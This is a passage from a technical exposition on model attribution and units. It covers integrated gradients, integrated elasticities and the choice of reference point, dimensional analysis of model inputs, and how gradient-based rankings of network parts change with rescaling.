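Here $r$ is the reference point, the smaller flat. Area gets 2 × (100 − 90) = 20, or 20,000 euros, and rooms get 5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The two attributions add up to the full price difference because the constant 50 is in both prices and cancels.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that every attribution needs a comparison with a reference point, because people who blame an outcome on a cause imagine the outcome without it. Gradient times input is then the special case in which the reference is all zeros.

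### Integrated gradients

The one-step form uses the gradient only at the actual input, so its attributions need not sum to the change in output when the model is nonlinear. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The one-step form attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, more than the actual increase of 86, because each derivative uses the final values of the other two inputs, which were lower before the change.

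The one-step form can also miss an effect completely. Srinivas and Fleuret's example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, rises from 0 to 1 and then flattens, so at $x = 2$, with a reference of 0, the one-step form gives the input no credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found the same flattening in a large image classifier. They brightened thirty photographs gradually from black to normal and recorded the score of the top category. The score levelled off for every photograph, and for most it did so at about a fifth of normal brightness. The gradient at the finished photograph therefore gives little information about what raised the score.

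Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$A_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a computer averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. The attributions add up to the difference in output because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - r_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives

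$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(r). \quad\blacksquare$$

For the importing firm, the attributions are 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which sum to 86. For the function that flattens, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the full rise. The flat's attributions remain 20 and 0 because its gradient is the same everywhere.

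### Changing the unit and the zero point

Suppose each input goes over to a new scale, $x_i' = c_i x_i + b_i$, and the reference goes with it, $r_i' = c_i r_i + b_i$. The constant $b_i$ cancels in the difference, which becomes $c_i(x_i - r_i)$. The point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the new line is the converted version of the point a fraction $\alpha$ along the old one, and the derivative there is $1/c_i$ times the old derivative. The factors cancel, so

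$$A_i' = c_i(x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{1}{c_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\,d\alpha = A_i. \quad\blacksquare$$

Dividing by $f(x) - f(r)$ also removes the output's unit from the one-step form, because changing that unit multiplies both the attributions and the difference by $k$.

Gradient times input attributed 597,000 euros to the year of construction on one calendar and 27,000 on another. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from a reference flat built in 1980 gives the flat from 1990 0.3 × 10 = 3 thousand euros on both. But the reference must be converted along with the input. Someone who switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit and keeps zero as the reference moves it from the freezing point of water to about −18 degrees Celsius.

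This property, affine scale invariance, comes from the economics of cost sharing, in which several parties divide the cost of a joint project. Friedman and Moulin (1999) required that the shares not depend on the units of the parties' demands. Sprumont and Wang (1996) also required that they not depend on where zero is placed, and Sun and Sundararajan applied both requirements to attribution. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020), Sundararajan and Najmi use the invariance to move any reference to zero, which lets them apply theorems about cost sharing to models. The invariance also repairs an argument for the straight-line path. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only a straight path always gives equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, questioned this, because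 a method can use a straight path whenever two inputs have equal values and equal references, and a curved path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, rule this out by adding affine scale invariance. If the input and the reference differ in every feature, changing the units and zero points can turn the reference into all zeros and the input into all ones. The path from zeros to ones must be straight because all inputs have equal values and equal references, so by the invariance the original path must be straight too.

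### Logarithms bend the path

Taking logarithms of the inputs is not a change of unit or zero point, and it turns a straight line into a curve. Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with the reference (1, 1) and the input (4, 2). The output rises from 1 to 8, so there are 7 units to divide. On the straight line, $x_1 = 1 + 3\alpha$ and $x_2 = 1 + \alpha$, and the attributions are

$$A_1 = 3\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\,d\alpha = 4.5, \qquad A_2 = \int_0^1 (1 + 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2.5.$$

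If an analyst replaces both inputs with their logarithms and then applies integrated gradients, the path is straight in the logarithms. In the original quantities it is $x_1 = 4^t$ and $x_2 = 2^t$, with $t$ from 0 to 1. The output along it is $8^t$, and the attributions are

$$A_1 = \ln 4\int_0^1 8^t\,dt = \ln 4\cdot\frac{7}{\ln 8} = 4.67, \qquad A_2 = \ln 2\cdot\frac{7}{\ln 8} = 2.33.$$

On a graph with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis and $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the attribution to $x_1$ is the area under the path between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 4$. The second path, $x_2 = \sqrt{x_1}$, lies above the straight line, so its attribution to $x_1$ is larger by the area between the two paths, which is 0.17.

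Multiplying either input by a constant changes neither result, so the choice of units gives no reason to prefer one path over the other. The straight line assumes that each input grows by the same amount at every step, while the other path assumes that it grows by the same percentage. The choice of path matters only for inputs that interact. In the price formula, each square metre adds 2,000 euros whatever the number of rooms, so every path gives 20 and 0.

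One alternative avoids the choice of path by changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over all orders. If $x_1$ changes first, it adds 3 and $x_2$ then adds 4. If $x_2$ changes first, it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 6. The averages are 4.5 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$. This method, which economists call Shapley–Shubik, evaluates the model only at combinations of old and new values, so taking logarithms of the inputs, or transforming them in any other way that preserves order, doesn't change the answer. Sun and Sundararajan proved that it always agrees with the straight-line method only if the model is a sum of products, each containing no input more than once, plus functions of single inputs.

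For other models, the two can differ sharply. Let the output be the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the whole rise of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input. The average over orders gives each input a half, because the output rises only once both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They object more firmly that averaging over orders requires computation that grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and that it uses combinations of reference and actual values that may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

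Neither method is protected against a different choice of variables. An advertiser in Sun and Sundararajan's paper pays for clicks on two kinds of advertisement:

| | Search: cost per click | Search: clicks | Content: cost per click | Content: clicks | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1.00 | 100 | $0.01 | 100 | $101 |
| After | $2.00 | 100 | $0.02 | 10,000 | $400 |

With the two kinds kept separate, the straight line attributes 150.50 dollars of the extra 299 to higher costs per click and 148.50 to more clicks. But the average cost per click over all advertisements fell from 50.5 cents to 4, because most clicks are now cheap. If the advertiser uses this average and the total number of clicks as the inputs, the straight line attributes about −2,397 dollars to the cost per click and about 2,696 to the number of clicks. Sun and Sundararajan find the first attribution more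 meaningful, which is hard to dispute when both prices have doubled.

### Integrated elasticities

The path that is straight in logarithms also allows a different split, of the ratio between two outputs instead of their difference. Let $x_i(t) = r_i^{\,1-t}x_i^{\,t}$, with all inputs and outputs positive. The logarithm of each input then grows at the constant rate $\ln(x_i/r_i)$, and the elasticity $E_i$ converts this into a growth rate of the output. Integrating over the path gives

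$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{f(r)} = \sum_i \ln\frac{x_i}{r_i}\int_0^1 E_i\big(x(t)\big)\,dt.$$

Each term is the average elasticity along the path times the logarithm of the ratio of the input's new value to its old value. In the product $x_1x_2$, both elasticities are 1 everywhere, so $x_1$ contributes $\ln 4$ and $x_2$ contributes $\ln 2$, for a total of $\ln 8$. An eightfold rise is three doublings, two from $x_1$ and one from $x_2$. For the two flats, area accounts for all of $\ln(270/250) = 0.077$, which is an average elasticity of 0.730 times $\ln(100/90) = 0.105$. These numbers have no unit, even when the output has one.

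For a product, this split is better because the inputs no longer interact. The input $x_1$ quadrupled, so its term is $\ln 4$ on every path, whatever happened to $x_2$. When the difference is split instead, the credit for $x_1$ depends on the value of $x_2$ while $x_1$ changes. For the price formula, splitting the difference is better, because an extra ten square metres always add 20,000 euros but are a larger percentage of the price in a flat with fewer rooms. Integrated elasticities therefore suit models in which effects multiply, and questions about how many times larger one output is than another. A firm that has to account for 86 euros of extra spending needs amounts that add up in euros.

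Economists use this form to compare incomes. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) takes the difference in log output per worker between two percentiles of the income distribution and splits it into integrals of elasticity terms for technology, capital relative to output, and workers' skills. If the elasticities are constant along the distribution, the integrals reduce to an older, simpler formula.

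Energy analysts convert the logarithmic shares back into amounts by multiplying them by $(f(x) - f(r))/\ln(f(x)/f(r))$. For the product this factor is 7/ln 8, which gives 4.67 and 2.33 again. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, apply the method to banks' forecasts of loan losses. An expected loss is the amount owed at default, times the probability of default, times the share of the debt that the bank then loses. A real loan either defaults or doesn't, so the actual value compared with the forecast probability is often zero, which has no logarithm. Mei and Lin replace the zeros with a tiny number such as $10^{-15}$. This barely changes the total, but the split can depend on which number is chosen, so they suggest trying several. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the "Why"*, object that the method suits only particular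 kinds of quantity, and they average over orders for the rest.

### Choosing the reference

A sceptic can reply that this only replaces an arbitrary choice of unit with an arbitrary choice of reference. If the reference is a flat of 100 square metres and 2 rooms, which costs 260,000 euros, then 0 euros of the price difference are attributed to area and 10,000 to rooms. With the 90-square-metre flat as the reference, the whole difference was attributed to area. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different references can lead to qualitatively different explanations of the same prediction.

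But choosing a reference is different from choosing a unit. Going from metres to feet changes no fact about the flats, so no fact can justify a ranking that changes with the unit. Changing the reference flat changes the question being asked, and people can state that question and argue about it. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of someone refused a bank loan. If the reference has the applicant's own age but a better education, age gets no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. They concede that somebody has to choose the reference and keep it in mind when reading the result. For medical models, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) describes an ideal reference as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the patient only in the inputs responsible for the diagnosis.

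Sometimes the question supplies the reference. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) want to explain why a bank's forecast differs from the previous one, so they use the previous run as the reference. Even then, the line between the two runs can be a problem, because a point halfway between two loan portfolios, or between two versions of a model's code, may be meaningless. Higgs and colleagues value an explicit reference because it makes the question clear, but they warn about the common choice, an average state. In a system with many variables, such as the weather, that state may never occur, and a model may behave oddly there.

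The sceptic's case is stronger for photographs, which have no natural reference like a previous run or a rival flat. The usual reference is a black image, so black pixels get zero attribution, as they do with gradient times input. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this poorly explains how a network recognised a blackbird. One remedy averages the results for a black and a white reference, and another averages the results over many training images used as references. The second avoids relying on a single reference image, but it makes the attributions depend on the dataset, as the gradient per standard deviation does.

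## Dimensional analysis of a model's inputs and output

The elasticity and the spread-scaled gradient begin with a derivative that has a unit and then cancel the unit. Dimensional analysis first combines the measured quantities into products and ratios without units. The next step is to find how one of these responds to another. Physicists and engineers have worked this way for more than a century, mostly to reduce the number of experiments they need. They argue that the choice of metre or second doesn't affect nature, so a law of nature must be a relation between numbers that don't depend on that choice. Units alone can therefore determine some elasticities, or even all of them, before anyone collects data.

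### Dimensions as exponents

Most physical units are products of powers of a few base units, such as the kilogram, the metre and the second. Speed, for example, has exponent 1 for metres and −1 for seconds. The exponents determine how a quantity's numerical value changes when the base units change. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the value of a length or a speed by 100 and the value of an area by 100².

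Suppose that the time a pendulum takes for one swing depends on its length, the strength of gravity and the mass of the weight.

| Quantity | Kilogram | Metre | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gravity | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Mass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Time of a swing (output) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) use the period of a pendulum to show how much follows from the units. Mass is the only input with kilograms, so no other input can cancel them, and the period can't depend on mass. Gravity is the only input with seconds, so it must enter with the power −1/2 to produce a time. Length must then enter with the power 1/2 to cancel gravity's metres. The period is therefore a constant times $\sqrt{\text{length}/\text{gravity}}$. The constant, which is $2\pi$ for small swings, has to come from theory or an experiment.

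The physicist Edgar Buckingham published the general theorem in 1914. Suppose a law gives an output as a function of $m$ positive inputs, and the same formula works in every system of units. If the inputs have $k$ independent units, the law relates a unitless version of the output to $m - k$ unitless products of powers of the inputs, called dimensionless groups. The number $k$ is the rank of the inputs' table of exponents and can be smaller than the number of base units. For example, as Villar and colleagues point out, three speeds contain both metres and seconds, but only as metres per second. So $k$ is 1, and the two groups can be the ratios of the second and third speeds to the first.

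The proof uses a special choice of units, as the proof about elasticities did. Pick $k$ inputs with independent units, and choose the base units so that each of these inputs has the value 1. The value of every other input is now its old value divided by a product of powers of the $k$ chosen inputs, which makes it a dimensionless group. The same goes for the output. Since the formula works in these units too, it gives the unitless output from $k$ ones and $m-k$ groups. $\blacksquare$

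The pendulum has three inputs and three independent units, so there are no dimensionless groups and only a constant remains. For wide swings, the starting angle also matters. An angle has no unit, so it is a group by itself, and the time becomes $\sqrt{\text{length}/\text{gravity}}$ times a function of the angle that the units do not determine.

### What the units require of the elasticities

The price formula had to change when the estate agent began to record areas in hundreds of square metres. Buckingham's theorem concerns formulas that stay the same when the units change, because every constant with a unit is one of the inputs. This constrains their derivatives.

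Make one base unit smaller by a factor $\lambda$, so that a quantity with the exponent 1 becomes $\lambda$ times as large a number. Let $a_i$ be the exponent of this base unit in input $i$, and $b$ its exponent in the output. Then

$$f(\lambda^{a_1}x_1, \dots, \lambda^{a_m}x_m) = \lambda^{b} f(x_1, \dots, x_m).$$

Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $\sum_i a_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i = b f$. Dividing by the output gives

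$$\sum_i a_i E_i = b. \quad\blacksquare$$

For each base unit, the inputs' elasticities, weighted by the inputs' exponents $a_i$ in that unit, add up to the output's exponent. Euler's theorem is the case in which every $a_i$ is 1. With $k$ independent units, $k$ independent equations constrain the $m$ elasticities, so only $m-k$ elasticities are free.

For the pendulum, the equation for kilograms is $E_{\text{mass}} = 0$, the equation for metres is $E_{\text{length}} + E_{\text{gravity}} = 0$, and the equation for seconds is $-2E_{\text{gravity}} = 1$. The elasticities are therefore 0 for mass, 1/2 for length and −1/2 for gravity. The angle appears in none of the equations, so they do not determine its elasticity, which is about 0.13 for a swing that starts 57 degrees from the vertical.

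These equations can supply sensitivities that are missing from the data. Gravity hardly varies on Earth, so a network trained on pendulums in one laboratory can't learn its effect. But if the network's learned elasticity for length is 1/2, the metre equation gives an elasticity of −1/2 for gravity. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the same pendulum should therefore take about 2.4 times as long to complete each swing.

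A model of liquid flowing through a pipe has five inputs. In slow, smooth (laminar) flow, the average velocity is proportional to the square of the diameter times the pressure gradient (the drop in pressure per metre of pipe), divided by the viscosity. The elasticities are the powers in this formula. The last column gives the elasticities for very turbulent flow, from the limit of the Colebrook equation, a standard engineering formula, with wall roughness at 2 per cent of the diameter.

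| Quantity | Kilogram | Metre | Second | Elasticity, laminar | Elasticity, very turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Viscosity | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Diameter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Roughness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Pressure gradient | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Velocity (output) | 0 | 1 | −1 | | |

For laminar flow, the sums are −1 + 1 = 0 for kilograms, 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 for metres and 1 − 2 = −1 for seconds, which match the last row. The turbulent elasticities are very different but satisfy the same three equations.

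Five inputs with three units leave two free elasticities. If an engineer measures $a$ for density and $b$ for roughness, the others must be $1 + a$ for the pressure gradient, $-1 - 2a$ for viscosity and $2 + 3a - b$ for diameter. Removing the units first leads to the same two numbers. With density $\rho$, viscosity $\mu$, diameter $D$, roughness $\varepsilon$, pressure gradient $G$ and velocity $V$, the theorem gives

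$$\frac{V\mu}{D^2 G} = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{D},\ \frac{\rho\, G D^3}{\mu^2}\right).$$

The elasticity of $\varphi$ is $b$ with respect to the first group and $a$ with respect to the second. In laminar flow $\varphi$ is constant at 1/32, so both elasticities are zero.

The groups are partly a matter of choice, which weakens the case for taking sensitivities only to them. Replacing $D$ with $\varepsilon$ in the second group gives $\rho G\varepsilon^3/\mu^2$, which also has no unit. But the elasticity for $\varepsilon/D$ would then be $b - 3a$ instead of $b$, because a different quantity stays fixed while $\varepsilon/D$ changes. In the very turbulent case, it would change from −0.19 to 1.31. The elasticities for the five original inputs are the same with either pair of groups.

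### Directions in which the output stays the same

A ridge function is constant along certain straight directions in its input space, as the height of a level ridge is constant along its length. It has the form $f(x) = g(A^{\top}x)$, where the matrix $A$ reduces the inputs to fewer weighted sums. In *Many physical laws are ridge functions*, Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino (2016) derive this form from Buckingham's theorem. Logarithms turn products of powers into weighted sums, so the output depends on only $m - k + 1$ weighted sums of the logarithms of the inputs. One sum corresponds to the product that supplies the output's unit, and each of the others corresponds to a dimensionless group.

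For the pipe, this gives three sums of five logarithms, which leaves two independent directions in which the velocity doesn't change. One is to multiply the density, viscosity and pressure gradient by the same factor. The other is to double the viscosity, diameter and roughness while halving the pressure gradient. In the laminar formula, the change in diameter then multiplies the velocity by 4, and the changes in viscosity and pressure gradient each multiply it by 1/2.

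A passive symmetry concerns only how we describe the same pipe, but doubling the diameter produces a different pipe. To predict how the new pipe behaves, we must also assume that no quantity with units matters besides these five inputs, and an experiment can refute that assumption.

Constantine and colleagues checked the result with a program that calculates the velocity from established formulas. They computed the gradient with respect to the logarithms of the inputs, which is the same as gradient times input, at 11 values of each input, or 161,051 combinations. They then averaged the products of its entries:

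$$C = \int \nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}\,p(x)\,dx.$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the inputs. Each eigenvalue of $C$ is the average squared slope of the output along one direction, so a zero eigenvalue means that the output never changes along that direction. Laminar flow had one non-zero eigenvalue and turbulent flow had three. The fourth was about $10^{-13}$, which is zero within numerical error. Laminar flow has only one because its elasticities are the same everywhere, so the gradient always points the same way. The program was bound to pass because it uses dimensionally consistent formulas, so the experiment checks the mathematics more than the behaviour of pipes.

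The units limit how many directions can matter but don't rank them. *Data-driven dimensional analysis* (Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino, 2017) uses the average gradient to choose among the possible groups. This time the output is the pressure loss and the velocity is an input, so the customary groups are the relative roughness $\varepsilon/D$ and the Reynolds number $\rho V D/\mu$, which is high in turbulent flow. For laminar flow, the most important group was the Reynolds number, with an eigenvalue of 0.022 against 0.00000003 for the second group. For very turbulent flow, it was the relative roughness. In between, it was a mixture, roughly the Reynolds number to the power 0.30 times the relative roughness to the power −0.43. The choice depends on the range of flows studied, much as a gradient per standard deviation depends on the dataset.

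Before removing the units, Constantine and colleagues found three non-zero eigenvalues even in their laminar case, where a single product of powers should give one. This may be because their ranges allow Reynolds numbers up to about 3,360, and the flow in their model becomes turbulent at about 3,000.

### Testing a trained network

An ordinary neural network can add metres to seconds, so its elasticities may violate the equations above. This can be tested without knowing the correct outputs. One backward pass gives the elasticities at any input, and for each unit, their sum weighted by the inputs' exponents should equal the output's exponent. If a network for laminar flow has an elasticity of 1.8 for diameter and the right values for everything else, the metre sum is 0.8 instead of 1.

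The network may have learned the effect of the diameter badly, but a network can also fail because it lacks an input. If the law depends on quantities that the network doesn't receive, their terms are missing from the sums, and the discrepancy has their units. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (del Rosario, Lee and Iaccarino, 2017) uses this to find such quantities. Suppose somebody studies very turbulent flow without recording the roughness. The elasticities for the other four inputs give the correct sums for kilograms and seconds, but the metre sum is 1.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 1.19 instead of 1. The missing quantity must therefore involve a length and neither a mass nor a time.

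The reasoning works even if every pipe in the data has the same roughness, in which case a plot of the data could not reveal its effect. The engineer Osborne Reynolds was in this position in 1883. He had made two pipes of different diameters from the same material, and his measurements fell roughly on a single curve. He needed a correction only when he turned to Henry Darcy's measurements on pipes of other materials, and he inferred from experience that roughness was the cause.

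For noisy experiments, del Rosario and colleagues avoid computing derivatives by drawing the logarithms of the inputs from independent normal distributions. The average derivative with respect to a log input then equals the average of the output times that log input's deviation from its mean, divided by its variance. They make the output unitless first, so each weighted sum should be zero, and they can use a standard statistical test to check whether the sums differ from zero by more than chance.

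The test can't detect a missing angle, because an angle has no unit. It also can't detect several missing quantities that affect the output only through a unitless combination. The sums also omit the elasticities of known quantities that stay constant during the experiment. If the units of these constant quantities together cover all the base units, the quantities could explain any discrepancy, and the test is useless.

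The missing quantity can also be a constant of nature. Villar and colleagues give the example of radiation from a hot body that absorbs all the light falling on it. Nineteenth-century physicists would have listed four inputs: the wavelength, the temperature, the speed of light, and Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. These have four independent units, including the kelvin, so they form no dimensionless groups. The intensity must therefore be proportional to the temperature and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, with elasticities of 1 and −4.

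This law is correct at long wavelengths and badly wrong at short ones. Around 1900, Max Planck found a formula that fits at all wavelengths by introducing a new constant, now called Planck's constant. It adds a fifth input and therefore one dimensionless group, so the elasticities can vary. At the wavelength where the radiation is most intense, they are 5 for temperature and 0 for wavelength. A network that correctly learned from accurate measurements would therefore fail the test with the original four inputs, and a network built to pass it would be wrong. Villar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover a missing constant.

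Modern analysts can leave out constants too. Glaws, Constantine and colleagues study generators that make electricity from a conducting fluid in a magnetic field in *Dimension reduction in MHD power generation models* (2018). They list seven inputs with four independent units, which leaves three dimensionless groups. They exclude the magnetic constant because it never varies, although it has a unit and appears in their equations. Counting it as an eighth input would give a fourth group.

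For the price of a flat, the test fails for all three units. With area and rooms as the only inputs, the square-metre sum is 0.741 and the sum for the unit "room" is 0.074, though both should be zero. The euro sum is 0 but should be 1. The test fails because the 50, the 2 and the 5 in the formula also have units. If they count as inputs, their elasticities are 0.185, 0.741 and 0.074. The euro sum is then 1, and the other two sums are zero because the 2 is per square metre and the 5 is per room.

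Any fitted formula can pass the test, since its coefficients can take whatever units it needs. The test is informative only when there is independent reason to think the list of constants is complete. Well-understood physics often provides such a reason, but nothing comparable exists for the housing market.

### Learning from unitless inputs

Where the list is complete, a model can satisfy the unit equations by construction. Villar and colleagues calculate dimensionless groups from the inputs, train a model such as a linear regression or a neural network to predict a unitless output from them, and multiply its prediction by a product of inputs that has the output's unit. They call the resulting model units-equivariant, which means that changing the units of the inputs multiplies the prediction by the corresponding conversion factor. Its weighted elasticities therefore have the correct sums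 at every input, even if its predictions are poor.

Their first test was to recover the formula for the energy of a weight swinging on a spring. The candidate terms were products of powers of nine quantities, such as the mass and the spring's natural length, with small whole-number exponents. There were 187,500 such products, but only 286 had no units. Regression on these 286 found the exact formula from 8,192 examples with least squares and from 128 with the lasso. The full list was too large for a direct comparison, so they added 500 randomly chosen products with units to the 286, and the regressions then failed to find the formula.

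In the second, harder test, two neural networks with the same number of parameters learned to predict the motion of two weights, one hanging from the other, both on springs. They trained on the same 30,000 examples, but one network used quantities with units and the other used unitless combinations. The table shows their average relative errors.

| Test data | Inputs with units | Unitless inputs |
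|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Every quantity containing kilograms multiplied by a factor between 3 and 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, spring constants and spring lengths from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 2 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

On familiar data, the difference between the networks is smaller than the variation between training runs. In the second row, the masses, spring constants and initial momenta of each example all grow by a common factor. This changes neither the motion nor the unitless inputs, so the second network had to do well. The first network had learned the wrong combined sensitivity to these quantities, despite its low error on familiar data. The third row is better evidence that unitless inputs help a network generalise, because the unitless inputs also take unfamiliar values. The second network's error is less than a quarter of the first's, though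 still seven times as large as on familiar data.

A third test used an ecological simulation of plants in a dry landscape. A linear regression predicted the average density of vegetation after 200 days from settings such as rainfall and the rate at which plants take up water. The simulation has 16 settings with four independent units, so there are 12 groups. With 1,000 simulations for training and 100 for testing, the mean squared error was 12.6 using the groups and their inverses, and 26.3 using the original settings and their inverses. Villar and colleagues treated litres and metres as independent units, although a litre is a thousandth of a cubic metre. They justify this on the grounds that the model never converts water volumes into distances. The choice matters because each additional independent unit removes one group.

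### Units inside a network

The hidden values of a language model have no physical units, but an October 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues treats them as if they had units. It defines the unit of a hidden value as the rule by which the value changes when someone rescales the network's internal quantities. The rules for units in physics then apply to each step of the calculation. Two lists of numbers must have the same unit before the network adds them, and multiplying two quantities multiplies their units. The input to an exponential must have no unit, because $e$ to the power of three metres would change if we wrote the length in feet.

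An attention step multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key to get a score, whose unit is the query's unit times the key's. An exponent cannot have a unit, so before the softmax exponentiates the scores, the network has to divide them by something with the same unit, such as the product of the typical sizes of queries and keys. Normalisation steps such as RMSNorm remove a unit by dividing a list by its own size.

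Since the loss has no unit, the gradient with respect to a hidden value has the inverse of that value's unit. Comparing raw gradients from two layers is therefore like comparing a number per metre with a number per second.

Kim and colleagues offer two diagnostics that cancel the units. One is gradient times input for every hidden value, with the loss as the output: $x_i\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_i$. The other gives a single number for a whole block of hidden values that share a unit:

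$$\Pi = \mathrm{RMS}(x)\cdot\mathrm{RMS}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}).$$

Here RMS is the root mean square of the entries. For hidden values (3, 4) and a gradient of (0.2, −0.1), the separate products are 0.6 and −0.4, and $\Pi$ is 3.54 × 0.158 = 0.56. Multiplying both hidden values by 10 divides the gradient by 10 and changes none of these numbers. Multiplying only the first value by 10 leaves the separate products the same but raises $\Pi$ to about 1.54. The two diagnostics can also lead to different conclusions about whether a block matters. With hidden values (3, 0) and a gradient of (0, 0.2), both products are zero, while $\Pi$ is 0.3.

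One of the paper's warning indices measures how much $\Pi$ varies from layer to layer. A high value is a reason to inspect a layer, but it doesn't prove an error. The indices depend on the units the analyst declares for quantities inside the network, and these units aren't facts about the quantities in the way that being a length or a time is in physics.

If a later step cancels any rescaling of a weight matrix's output, the loss has degree 0 in those weights, so the products of each weight and its gradient must add up to zero. Kim and colleagues predicted whether this would happen for 54 combinations of architecture and matrix type, and all 54 predictions held in eight trained models with 124 million parameters each. They also trained networks to solve physical equations, which requires adding an error in the data to an error in the equation, and the two can have different units. Dividing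 each error by a typical value with the same unit kept the relative error of the solutions at or below 0.015 while the physical units varied by a factor of 10,000. Weighting the two errors equally and adjusting their weights automatically both did worse in at least one system of units.

Ignoring the internal units can cause practical problems. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines the common practice of ranking a network's parts by the size of their parameter gradients. An attention step consists of several parallel heads, each with its own query and key weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves every score the same, so the predictions and the gradients with respect to the network's inputs don't change. But the gradient for the query weights becomes ten times smaller, and the gradient for the key weights ten times larger.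 Kim proves that, as long as these gradients aren't zero, rescaling each head by a suitable factor can produce any ranking of the heads.

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing parts of it. In the largest of 14 audits of pruning, Kim used a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Two versions of the model made identical predictions and differed only in such factors. Kim used raw gradients to select 22 heads for removal from each version, and the two selections differed in four heads. After pruning, one version classified 94.84 per cent of the sentences correctly and the other 50.92 per cent, about the same as guessing.

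Some methods for compressing networks also rescale weights in this way, without intent to mislead, when they equalise weight sizes before pruning. Multiplying each weight by its gradient cancels the rescaling factors, just as multiplying each input by its gradient cancels the features' units. Another remedy is to balance the paired weights' sizes before measuring the gradients. In every audit, this led to the same decisions for both versions.

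## Whether zero on the scale means none

Changing an input's unit does not change its elasticity or its gradient times input, but moving its zero point does, as in the example of the year of construction. Supporters and critics of these measures disagree about how much this matters.

### One temperature on three scales

Suppose a kiosk's daily sales of cold drinks follow the formula

sales = 100 + 2·T,

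where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. On a day with 20 °C the kiosk sells 140 drinks. In Fahrenheit the formula becomes 64.4 + 1.11·T, and in kelvin it becomes −446.3 + 2·T. All three versions predict 140 drinks for this day.

| Scale | Temperature | Derivative | Gradient times input | Elasticity | One per cent of the temperature, in Celsius degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
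| Fahrenheit | 68 | 1.11 | 75.6 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Kelvin | 293.15 | 2 | 586.3 | 4.19 | 2.93 |

A degree is the same size in Celsius and in kelvin, so the difference between 0.29 and 4.19 comes entirely from the position of zero. Adding a constant $b$ to an input leaves the derivative unchanged, and the new elasticity is

$$\frac{x+b}{y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = E + \frac{b}{y}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

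Unless the derivative is zero, the elasticity can take any value, positive or negative, depending on the choice of $b$. At −10 °C the kiosk sells 80 drinks, and the elasticity is −0.25 in Celsius but 0.19 in Fahrenheit, although sales rise with temperature on both scales.

Measures that don't multiply by the input avoid the problem. The semi-elasticity, for example, is 1.43 per cent per degree in both Celsius and kelvin. Differences from a reference point also avoid it. Compared with a day of 10 °C, the temperature accounts for 20 extra drinks on all three scales.

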